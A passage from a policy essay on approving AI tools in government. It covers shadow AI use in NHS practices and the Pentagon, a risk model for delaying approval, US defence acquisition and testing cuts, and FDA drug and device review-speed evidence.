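Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), advice from a committee that represents family doctors, lists what a practice had to check to comply, including two sets of NHS data and technology standards, a cybersecurity certificate, independent attempts to break into the product, a clinical safety assessment and a data protection assessment. Software that summarised medical information also had to be registered as a Class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk category. Each practice had to satisfy itself that a product met these requirements, and a small practice has no security engineers. David Wrigley, a leader of the British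 Medical Association's committee for family doctors, told Sky News that doctors lacked the technical knowledge to do this and wanted NHS England to check the products for them.

Slow approval was part of the problem. A product that connects to a practice's record system needs a separate NHS approval, and Essex LMC reported that delays in granting it had left compliant products unevenly available. Whether a doctor could get one depended partly on which record system the practice used. But the delays weren't the only cause. The standards had been public for only about two months when NHS England found the unapproved tools in wide use, and suppliers were selling these tools directly to doctors. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, had already said he had heard "down the pub" that some clinicians were using AI for their notes before their practice or trust had caught up.

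On 16 January 2026, 221 days after the June warning letter, NHS England published a registry of 19 suppliers, announced in *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026). The suppliers certify themselves. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* states that the organisation only makes preliminary checks that applications are complete and does not endorse any supplier. Doctors who had followed the letter and waited therefore got a shorter list of products, but no test results for them.

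A team led by Great Ormond Street Hospital in London evaluated one such tool in more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine sites. Clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, and appointments were 8.2% shorter. These are good reasons to want the tool, but the evaluation didn't measure how often the other products on the registry misreport what a patient said.

On 29 July 2026 the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, decided that some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices under the current law. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) told hospitals about the decision. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that these tools also interpret speech and select what matters. It also pointed out that suppliers had previously needed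 Class 1 registration to join the registry. So in June 2025 a doctor may have had to give up a note-taking tool partly because it lacked a registration that the regulator later decided it did not need. Tools that mishandled patient data still failed the other requirements.

Neither Sky News nor the doctors' committee says how many unapproved tools there were or how many patients, if any, they harmed. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, has since opened an inquiry, *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, which may provide those figures.

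### Soldiers and Palantir

Soldiers had a similar problem before chatbots existed. The US Army stored and analysed intelligence in its own system, the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A). In July 2010 Major General Michael Flynn, then the senior US military intelligence officer in Afghanistan, sent an urgent request for better analysis software and warned that the shortfall was causing deaths. Several units asked for software from Palantir, a data-analysis company whose products Marines and special operations troops already used. The Army granted some requests but resisted others because it was relying on DCGS-A to meet the need. In 2012 testers judged DCGS-A unsuitable and unable to withstand a cyberattack.

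Palantir sued the Army in 2016. A federal court ruled that the Army had broken a law that requires it to consider commercial products before paying to develop a new one, and an appeals court agreed in 2018. In 2019, nearly nine years after Flynn's request, Palantir won a contract to replace part of DCGS-A.

Palantir's software needed servers, support staff and access to classified data, so an analyst in Kandahar could not just start using it. Units had to ask for it, so Army headquarters could see from their requests that soldiers were unhappy with DCGS-A, whether or not it listened. A caseworker with a chatbot on her phone doesn't need to ask. Her agency may never learn that its approved tool can't read scanned pages, which makes unapproved AI harder to manage than the Army's dispute was.

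### The US military's first chatbots

In September 2023 the Space Force told its members to stop using web-based generative AI on government computers until it had approved a tool, because it was worried about data security. In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot named after NIPRNet, the Pentagon's main unclassified network. Staff could use it to try the technology without sending government information to a commercial service. The Army had its own chatbot, and in April 2025 it blocked NIPRGPT on its networks, also over data security. NIPRGPT was then approved for airmen, but a soldier who found a way to use it would have been using unapproved AI.

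The Pentagon's in-house AI tools reached few people. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that about 80,000 people were using generative AI, on "homebrew, bespoke models", when the second Trump administration began (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, gave the same figure for December 2025, eleven months later (DefenseScoop, 2026). On either date, that was under 3% of a workforce of three million.

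Officials can count logins to their own systems but can't see what people type on their phones, so the 80,000 are almost certainly users of approved tools. If the 27% that Thomson Reuters found among government professionals also applied to the Pentagon, about 800,000 people there would have been using unapproved tools, ten times as many. Troops probably have less opportunity and more to lose than a city planner, so the real number may be far lower, but even a tenth of that estimate would equal the number using approved tools.

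### Take-up is not displacement

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal grew much faster. DefenseScoop reported 1.5 million users in mid-June 2026, and Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, put the figure at close to 1.7 million by 2 July. Mazol still gave 1.7 million on 22 September, and estimated that half a million of those people used generative AI almost every day. Within two days, Graham (2026) reported a higher weekly figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

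If both September figures count people, they can't both be right, because a portal can't have more users in one week than in total. Mazol's total had not changed since early July, so he was probably repeating an old figure. Even the lower figure, 57% of the workforce, is impressive for a system less than a year old.

None of these numbers measures how shadow AI use changed. Suppose 30 of an employer's 100 staff use personal chatbots for work, and 57 of the 100 start using a new approved tool. The 57 could include all 30 shadow users, who have now dropped their personal accounts, or they could all be people who had never used AI at work, while the 30 carry on as before. The employer sees 57 users in both cases.

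The Pentagon has replaced some of its own approved tools with other approved tools. In June it moved GAMECHANGER, an older in-house search tool, into GenAI.mil, according to the Department of War. Vincent reported for DefenseScoop that the Navy has made GenAI.mil mandatory for its users. The Coast Guard is developing its own chatbot, although its staff can also use GenAI.mil.

The survey evidence suggests that approved tools only partly displace unapproved ones. BlackFog found that 34% of employees used free versions of AI tools that their company had approved, perhaps because they already had an account or did not have a licence for the protected version. Forrester also writes that shadow AI persists where agencies provide authorised tools, though it gives no figures. In Public First's American sample, 89% of public servants who used AI at work had access to a tool through their organisation,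 but that figure includes publicly available tools, so it shows little about access to protected ones.

An agency could measure whether an approved tool replaces unapproved ones. It could count visits to consumer chatbot sites from its network for a few months before and after the tool arrives, and run the same anonymous survey in both periods. The logs would not capture use on personal phones, and the survey would undercount if staff hid their use. The agency would learn much more by opening the tool to half of its offices first, because the other half would show how fast unapproved use was changing anyway. The Pentagon lost that comparison by opening GenAI.mil to everyone at once.

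Staff who switch to an approved tool can also switch back as it falls behind. The version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil was probably about six months old when it arrived. Someone who gave up a personal account for an approved tool in September may go back to that account in March, when the public model can do something the approved one can't.

### When waiting is the riskier choice

These uncertainties matter because they decide whether delay reduces risk at all. Suppose that during the wait a share s of the staff use a shadow tool, with a risk of r_s per person each month, and that the others use no AI. The average risk per member of staff is s × r_s. If the agency approves a tool quickly and everyone uses it, the average risk is r_q, the risk of the quickly approved tool. Waiting is safer only if

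s × r_s < r_q, which means s < r_q / r_s

If the quickly approved tool carries a risk of 4 per user and the shadow tool a risk of 10, waiting is riskier than quick approval once more than 40% of staff use shadow tools. In an office of 100 people, quick approval would bring a total risk of 400. Waiting would bring 300 if 30 people used shadow tools and 500 if 50 did.

On these invented numbers, an office where 27% of staff use unapproved AI, the share Thomson Reuters found, should wait. Quick approval would be safer only if the unapproved tool were more than 3.7 times as risky as the approved one. German offices, where most people say they don't use AI secretly, would have even more reason to wait.

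The simple version assumes that everyone uses the approved tool and that nobody keeps a personal account. If a share a of the staff take up the approved tool and a share u go on using shadow tools, the condition becomes

s − u < a × r_q / r_s

The table compares four outcomes in an office of 100 people, 27 of whom use shadow tools, so waiting carries a total risk of 270. Displacement, on the left, is the share of staff that approval moves off shadow tools.

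| People using the approved tool | People still using shadow tools | Total risk after quick approval | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 400 | Wait |
| 57 | 0 | 228 | Approve |
| 57 | 10 | 328 | Wait |
| 57 | 27 | 498 | Wait |

At the Pentagon's take-up of 57%, quick approval is safer if it ends all use of unapproved AI, but riskier if ten people in 100 continue using it. Measuring how much unapproved use stops after approval could therefore reverse the decision, but counting users could not.

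The formula understates the risk of waiting in one respect, because it assigns zero risk to people who don't use AI. A caseworker who summarises a long file by hand also makes mistakes. If working without AI carries a risk of 2, the limit in the simple version falls from 40% to 25%, and an office where 27% of staff use unapproved AI should approve quickly.

The 40% limit also counts only the risk during the wait. Suppose an agency delays a tool for a year and uses the time for real testing, which cuts the tool's risk from 4 to 2 for the following two years. Over all three years, the limit rises to 80%, so waiting is safer even in an office with many shadow users. The limit stays at 40% if the request only sits in a queue and the risk is still 4 at the end, or if testers could have made the same improvement while staff were already using the tool.

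Nobody has measured the risks of approved and unapproved tools, and the ratio between them must differ from task to task. When an official drafts a press release from public information, a personal chatbot is hardly riskier than an approved one. Waiting for approval is then safer for any realistic share of staff using unapproved tools, but only because it keeps most people from using AI. When the file contains medical records, the unapproved tool may be many times riskier, and waiting could stop being safer once a few per cent of staff use one. An agency can't apply the same threshold to all its work.

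An agency may be able to approve some uses of AI without approving all of them. Public First recommends "safe harbour" rules, which explicitly permit low-risk uses such as drafting and summarising. An agency could let staff use a commercial chatbot for public information within weeks and keep personal data out until the full review is finished. Blocking chatbot sites on the office network would be quicker, but Forrester and Butler both warn that bans lead staff to hide their use. A caseworker could still photograph a file with her phone and upload it to a chatbot.

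## What happened when defence approvals were shortened

If long approvals push staff towards unapproved tools, the obvious remedy is to approve official tools sooner. The US Department of Defense has been trying to speed up approvals since March 2025, for weapons as well as office software, and has cut the number of its independent testers by about half over the same period.

### What each reform removes

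In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, told the department to use the software acquisition pathway as the preferred route for the software in its weapons, complaining that it still bought software as if it were hardware. Under the pathway, programme offices write a short requirements document instead of a long one that fixes every feature years ahead, and agree with the future users how to work together. On paper, this removes no security testing, since GAO explains that every programme must go through the same series of cybersecurity tests whichever route it takes. Testers begin by studying how an attacker could get in, and end with a mock attack on a unit that is using the system.

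The overhaul of November 2025 goes further. According to Military Times (2026), Hegseth said in a speech that he meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He would accept more purchases that go wrong if troops got what they needed sooner. Besides closing the joint requirements process, the department plans to replace the analysis of alternatives, a formal comparison of different ways to meet a need. It will also fit test plans to the size and type of each programme, and reviewers of a prototype's readiness may look only at whether its parts work together. Programme offices therefore lose a planning stage, and testers may run fewer tests. The overhaul does add one check, which is that middle-tier programmes are supposed to have plans for getting unfinished technology ready.

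The strategy of 9 January 2026 covers only AI. In it, Hegseth orders the chief digital and AI office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion" (Department of War, 2026). A vendor that delivers quickly could therefore beat one whose model makes fewer mistakes. The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

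Hegseth wants to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, security authorisations, testing, contracting and hiring, which could mean whatever slows those things down. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that authorisations and tests are themselves blockers, as critics say he treats them. Officials could cite the sentence to justify either faster tests or fewer tests.

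Hegseth's much-quoted line that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" is also ambiguous. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to do what people intend, but officials often use it to mean getting offices to agree. The line comes between remarks on cycle times and adoption rates, so he may have meant agreement between offices. Whichever he meant, he gave staff no evidence about the size of either risk.

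Hegseth also ordered the AI office to track how quickly projects deploy, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. Future funding will depend largely on use and effect on missions. "Mission impact" could include errors, but he did not ask for an error rate. The closest he came was ordering benchmarks for "model objectivity", which he did not define.

President Trump backed the 30-day limit in a national security memorandum on 5 June 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that the memorandum names assurance, meaning evidence that AI systems are reliable and controllable, as one of its four pillars. But Trump gave no office responsibility for assurance and directed no money to it.

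### What the board has waived

The department does not appear to have published any of the board's waivers. Hegseth called the board a "barrier removal SWAT team" in the research and engineering office, according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Kane and Chaudhry credit the reforms with clearing obstacles that were "long overdue for removal", but they don't name a waiver. The public text of the strategy does not require the board to explain its decisions.

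The board can waive only non-statutory rules, so it cannot waive the law that forbids full-rate production of a major weapon before operational testing is complete. It seems able to waive the cybersecurity tests that apply to every route, because those come from a department instruction. Most office AI tools never come near full-rate production, so the law protects them much less than it protects a fighter jet.

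Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Kirkland (2026), in *Professor*, that the strategy also does not mention compensating controls, which are substitute protections for a waived rule. If the board let an office skip a test before deployment, for example, it could require the office to start with 200 users and review their complaints after a month. The board may well do this, but it doesn't have to.

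The 30-day limit has not worked so far for the best-documented model, ChatGPT, which probably took 179 days to reach the Pentagon's portal. Much of that time went on building a secure environment, which is still necessary when a board waives paperwork.

Thirty days would be enough for real testing if testers were ready on the day of release, since five specialists can check 3,000 answers in two and a half weeks. Finding enough testers is harder. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2026 the department went from one approved AI vendor on its most highly classified networks to eight. If each vendor released a model every 60 days, there would be about 49 models a year to test. At 500 hours each, testing them on just one kind of task would take about 12 full-time specialists.

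Twelve people is very few for a department of three million. The office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026, according to a GAO audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). That office may not run tests itself, but the empty posts suggest that oversight has not been a hiring priority.

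The Army is trying to shorten the testing itself. According to Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, it opened Project Gatekeeper on 23 October to speed up security accreditation for software vendors, and it plans to have advanced AI models do part of the security testing. It is too early to say whether the models will find as many flaws as human assessors do. If they do, the Army would save time without reducing scrutiny.

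### Fewer independent testers

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the operational test office. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the authorised civilian posts in each part of the office:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
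| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Other counts from before the cut are higher, possibly because the table leaves out units that the reorganisation abolished. Breaking Defense gives 126 posts, of which 106 were filled, and CBS News, in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*, gives 118. All the counts give 30 after the cut.

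The office has since rebuilt its cyber team almost completely, which is good for AI systems because attacks are among their main risks. The land warfare team is still about a quarter of its old size.

Hegseth justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected how quickly the department could get the best systems to troops. He also expected to save $300 million a year, about four-fifths of the office's running costs, which CBS News put at about $377 million. Much of the saving was to come from outside analysts, because he also ended all contractor support. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that had supplied the office's technical experts, had to stop work. GAO found that this disrupted access to test data for about two months.

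The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had been at least 237 in each of the previous four years. Some programmes had finished testing, and the department had cancelled or merged others. The office dropped the rest because it decided they no longer needed oversight. GAO does not say how many programmes were in each group, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the cuts.

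Even with the shorter list, each civilian post in the office covers more programmes than before, up from about 3.0 to 3.8 based on GAO's figures. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to watch, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also said that weapons were more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls".

A fault is a worse problem if it is undocumented. Because testers reported in 2001 that the Navy's new targeting pod could not reliably guide bombs, commanders knew not to use it for that and did not have to discover the fault in combat.

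Staff also fear that the services could choose the middle tier of acquisition to avoid operational tests. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, Military Times reported, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. GAO did not report a case in which a service had used this route to avoid tests. It also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

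The cuts seem unlikely to save much time. If the office's 2014 study was right that tests delay weapons mostly by revealing faults, a smaller test office would speed up delivery mainly by missing faults.

### Results on the fast route for weapons

The middle tier predates these reforms, so it has had time to produce results. GAO found that between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes it examined began with immature technology. Engineers rate technologies on a nine-level readiness scale, and GAO generally counts one as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Some of the 18 started at level 3 or 4, which is closer to a laboratory experiment.

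Programmes that start with immature technology have about five years to finish work that often takes longer. Several ended with nothing that troops could use. The Navy ended its middle-tier work on a hypersonic anti-ship missile early, without delivering any capability, and the Pentagon cancelled the missile. Eight programmes that started with immature technology are still on the middle-tier route, and seven of them have technology that needs more work.

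Some programme offices did not know what they had to develop. Eleven programmes started without identifying their critical technologies, the new ones that the whole system depends on. The Army did not identify the XM30 infantry vehicle's critical technologies until seven years after the vehicle joined the middle tier, and several turned out to be immature.

The department's rules don't clearly require a programme to have mature technology when it enters the middle tier. This fast route also skips many of the reviews at which someone would normally ask about it. In July 2026 GAO recommended adding such a requirement, and the department agreed.

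These results don't prove that the traditional route would have done better. The Navy used that route for its Constellation frigate and cut the order from 20 ships to two after years of trouble with the design. Immature technology is a problem on any route, and failing after five years at least wastes less time than failing after 13.

The F-15EX fighter did well on the fast route, reaching full-rate production within five years. It is a new version of a jet that the Air Force has flown since the 1970s, and all its critical technologies were at level 7 or higher when it entered the route. Its success is unusual, because only one of the four programmes that joined the middle tier for rapid fielding has fully moved into production.

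According to Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*, senior sponsors and a dedicated budget helped the AI programme Project Maven go from training its algorithms to live use in under a year. It began by detecting objects in drone video, a task narrow enough for staff to check the software's findings against the video.

Maven has since grown far beyond that task. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. That figure is evidence of speed, but it doesn't measure how many of the targets were correct, as a test would have to.

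A commercial AI model may be untested on the department's own task, even though it has worked for millions of people and so looks as mature as the F-15EX. For choosing targets, it could be nearer to level 4 on the readiness scale.

### The Army's battlefield prototype

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is an Army system that combines data on targets, supplies, airspace and friendly units on soldiers' screens. In July 2025 the Army awarded Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, a $100 million contract for a prototype, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies as partners. Anduril said that it had the prototype working in a field test eight weeks later. One of its managers said in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) that the company was "not waiting to create some sort of perfect system".

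*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes an internal security memo written on 5 September by Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype. He found that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no log of what users did. It also ran applications from other companies that the Army had never assessed. One of these had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy could probably get into it and stay there undetected.

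By 2 October, less than four weeks after the memo, the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, had said that the Army and the developer had triaged and mitigated the vulnerabilities (Collins, 2025). Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform.

Critics of Silicon Valley's habits took the memo as proof that moving fast is a bad way to build vital military equipment. The Army argued that its process had worked, since a reviewer found the flaws early and engineers fixed them. I think the Army has the better argument about timing. Chiulli examined the prototype about two months after the contract, while it was still in exercises. If the Army had waited for a finished product, he might have found the same flaws years later, when they would have cost much more to fix.

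The critics are right that this kind of review is useful. The companies had built a system for classified data without basic controls on who could see what, and they had either missed the problem or not thought it urgent. An official with the power to refuse authorisation caught it. If the Barrier Removal Board interprets "blockers" the way its critics fear, it would waive this sort of review.

The evidence that engineers fixed the flaws also comes only from the Army and its contractor. The public knows about the memo because journalists obtained it, and the Army has not published a second assessment.

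The system, which in September 2025 could not record what its users did, has since shown some signs of improvement. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The Army now scans the code of every application before it enters the system, and cybersecurity teams keep scanning while soldiers use it. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving strangely and automatically isolated it.

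The exercise also revealed ordinary problems. Some soldiers lost access to parts of the system when connections failed, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. In an earlier version, troops had to type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, a problem no code scan would have found. The vendors changed this after commanders pushed them to.

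On 29 July, after ten months of prototyping, the Army declared the system ready for more units. The commander of the division that tried it called it "functional but not optimized", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The people who judged it ready either run the programme or use it, and the Army has asked for $4 billion for fiscal 2027 to continue. They may be right, but PAC-3 also had a good record until soldiers tested it under independent oversight.

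### Whether adversaries set the pace

Hegseth's case for speed is that rivals are adding AI to their forces, so an army that updates its systems more slowly will lose its lead. He also argues that the losses from a late system are as real as the losses from a faulty one. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll similarly says that the biggest risk to national defence is "not moving fast enough".

Researchers at the National Defense University accept part of this. In the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, they write that rival states' plans for "intelligentized warfare" put real pressure on US forces to adopt AI faster, but that the same pressure can make an institution less willing to evaluate what it adopts.

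Tillipman's objections are legal. Hegseth ordered that AI contracts let the department put the system to "any lawful use". She argues that this reverses the usual bargaining, so that the government must justify adding oversight, and that it affects audit rights, data rights and testing obligations in every AI purchase. Buyers under pressure to sign quickly will not always add that oversight.

She also expects "model objectivity" to cause problems, because a losing bidder can protest a criterion that nobody has defined. A protest delayed the Army's helicopter-protection device by six months, so Hegseth's vague rule could slow some purchases even though he wrote it to speed them up.

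The two sides could both be right, because they are mostly talking about different systems. Software that recognises drones has to keep up with an enemy, but a chatbot that drafts travel policies does not. The 30-day limit covers both, and most users of the Pentagon's portal do office work, where an extra month of testing would do little harm.

Even for combat systems, the race argument assumes that troops will use what they get, which Kane and Chaudhry doubt. They argue that operators will learn to distrust a model if nobody has identified where it fails, and will then work around it. They cite a benchmark on which advanced models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those models are now old and current ones probably do better, but the wide range still matters because a soldier needs to know which kinds of question to avoid.

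### Why the evidence is still thin

Most of the evidence that could settle this does not exist yet. A middle-tier programme that started in January 2026 has until about 2031 to deliver. Hegseth wanted the first demonstrations of his seven priority AI projects by July 2026, but Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the date and has not said how the projects are going. Congress told the test office to report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, but the report had not arrived by May. A separate analysis of the office's workload was still under way in June.

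The department shortened requirements, cut testers, added vendors and moved to a new software route within about a year. If systems fielded in 2027 turn out well or badly, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

The counts of faults will be misleading as well. The operational test office has fewer testers and a shorter list of programmes to oversee, so it will probably publish fewer bad verdicts even if the weapons are no better. A fair comparison would need the number of faults that users report per system in use, for programmes with and without independent oversight. Researchers could compare the roughly 95 middle-tier efforts that the office doesn't oversee with the 15 that it does, though it presumably chose to oversee the riskier ones.

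Much less would be enough for the Barrier Removal Board. It meets every month, so it could record each rule it waives, the system the waiver covers and the protection that replaces the rule, then check a year later what went wrong. It could keep entries on classified systems secret and still show them to GAO.

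## What faster and slower reviews did to drugs and medical devices

Nobody yet keeps records that would allow a comparison of fast and slow approval for AI purchases, so the closest comparison comes from medicine. Regulators approve many new drugs and devices every year, some quickly and some slowly, and then record for years which ones cause problems.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly judges tests that the maker has already run. According to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020), a company usually tests a drug on people for five to ten years, then submits an application that can run to 100,000 pages. FDA staff study it, decide whether to approve the drug, and settle the dose and the warnings on the label. The FDA can therefore save time by spending fewer months on the same evidence or by asking for less evidence. Many studies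 confuse the two.

### Approvals just before a deadline

Before 1992 the FDA had no deadline for reviewing a drug, and patient groups and companies complained about the wait. Congress then let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and set deadlines in exchange. The FDA had to finish 90% of reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars. It had six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant advance over existing treatments, and 12 months (later ten) for the rest. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

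In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before their review deadlines later had more safety problems. FDA officials challenged the finding the same year. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) makes the argument more fully, using a longer run of drugs.

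The first test was whether deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions. Among priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped to a twelfth of its peak. Staff have much less reason to hurry once a deadline has passed. Before the law, there was no such jump in the sixth month.

They then followed 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007, and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. The comparison adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same condition. The ranges in the table are based on the paper's standard errors.

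| Problem after approval | Near-deadline drugs relative to others | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A dosage form taken off the market | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The range for withdrawals is wide because the FDA and companies rarely withdraw drugs, so the direction of that result is more trustworthy than its size.

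One objection is that drugs still under review near the deadline may be the difficult ones, which would have had more problems however long the FDA took. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching near-deadline drugs to similar drugs approved at other times. They acknowledge that the results vary somewhat with the method, but none of their checks produced a significant result in the opposite direction. However, matching can account only for recorded characteristics, not for doubts that reviewers never wrote down. Cohen and colleagues, whose own findings support Carpenter's, still cite the FDA officials' reply and a 2017 paper by Schick and colleagues as evidence that the original finding is not robust.

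Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from the last weeks of a review, when staff write the label and consult outside experts. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they rushed to finish labels at the end. Expert committees also reviewed a smaller share of drugs after deadlines took effect. It is less certain that they were especially likely to skip near-deadline drugs, because that difference was significant in only one of two analyses.

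The pattern appears even where there is no legal deadline. Cohen and colleagues found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea made 18.6% of their drug approvals in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved during these surges had more reports of hospitalisation, life-threatening reactions and death in the American data. The December drugs were no more novel than the rest, and companies did not seem to time their applications for when reviewers would be tired.

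Reports of harm are a rough measure, because there are more of them for a popular drug than for an obscure one. But deadlines set by Congress and by the calendar seem to have had similar effects. Cohen and colleagues also cite research that found a similar surge in federal agencies' spending, so an office that approves an AI tool in the last week of the financial year should probably check it again a month later. They suggest a similar check for drugs, a "holding tank" in which regulators would re-examine some approvals from busy periods.

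### Short reviews with fewer problems

The drugs with the shortest reviews did not have the worst safety records, so haste alone does not explain the safety problems. Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs, approved by the FDA between 2001 and 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted 123 safety events: 61 black-box warnings, 59 FDA safety communications and three withdrawals. About a third of the drugs had at least one.

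Healio (2017) reports their estimates of how each factor was associated with the rate of events, adjusted for the others. Drugs approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of events, which agrees with Carpenter's finding, although the two samples overlap. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had 0.46 times the rate.

A drug can belong to both groups. A priority drug approved in its sixth month has had a review of about 180 days that ended just before its deadline. Multiplying the two estimates gives 0.46 × 1.9 ≈ 0.87, so on these figures it would have slightly fewer problems than a drug whose long review ended well away from a deadline.

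Short reviews are probably a sign of good evidence rather than a cause of safer drugs, since staff can approve a drug quickly when its trials are clear and its side effects are mild. An agency could expect the same of AI tools, and a quick approval should not count against a well-tested one. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra months of review protect patients.

Drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times the rate of events. Accelerated approval saves time mainly by changing the evidence required. The FDA accepts an early sign that a drug works, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone has shown that patients live longer, so the company can apply sooner and with less data.

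### Devices that reached Europe first

Europe and the United States required different amounts of evidence for medical devices. In Europe, a maker had to show that a device performed as intended and was probably safe, and only some high-risk devices needed clinical tests. The United States required trials in patients for high-risk devices, through a process called premarket approval. Most other devices could use a lighter process, 510(k) clearance, by showing that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale.

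Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, used this difference to study 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that Europe had approved between 2005 and 2010. They searched regulators' databases up to January 2016 for safety alerts and recalls. Of the 232 devices that Europe approved first, 62 (27%) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) that the United States approved first. After adjusting for the type of device, the size of the company and other factors, the rate was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe, with a range of 1.4 to 6.2. For recalls alone, it was 4.6 times as high, according to NeuroNews International's *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*.

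This comparison mixes differences in time and evidence, but the size of the time gap helps to separate them. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that Europe was ahead by a median of one month for devices that needed only 510(k) clearance in the United States, and by 36 months for those that needed a new premarket approval. The long delay therefore arose where the United States demanded patient trials, and a good part of it was probably the time needed to run them.

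The comparison has some weak points. Companies choose where to launch, and they may take their less mature products to Europe first. The Europe-first group also includes 103 devices that the United States had not approved at all, some of which it might have refused. Hwang and colleagues describe the Europe-first products as being at an earlier stage of development, which could explain part of the difference. Europe has since replaced the rules they studied.

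The pattern appears to reverse when the strict and light routes within the United States are compared. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) examined 28,556 devices and found that those with premarket approval, the stricter route, had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of those with 510(k) clearance, and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. This doesn't show that trials make devices dangerous, because the stricter route is used for riskier devices, such as implants that can kill a patient. Other studies of the two routes disagree with one another, as the *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (2025) notes. Hwang's comparison is less affected by differences in device risk, because every device in it had passed the same European rules.

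Anyone who compares AI purchases can make the same mistake. An agency will examine a system that decides benefit claims more carefully than one that books meeting rooms, but the benefits system may still cause more trouble.

### Recalls of AI devices

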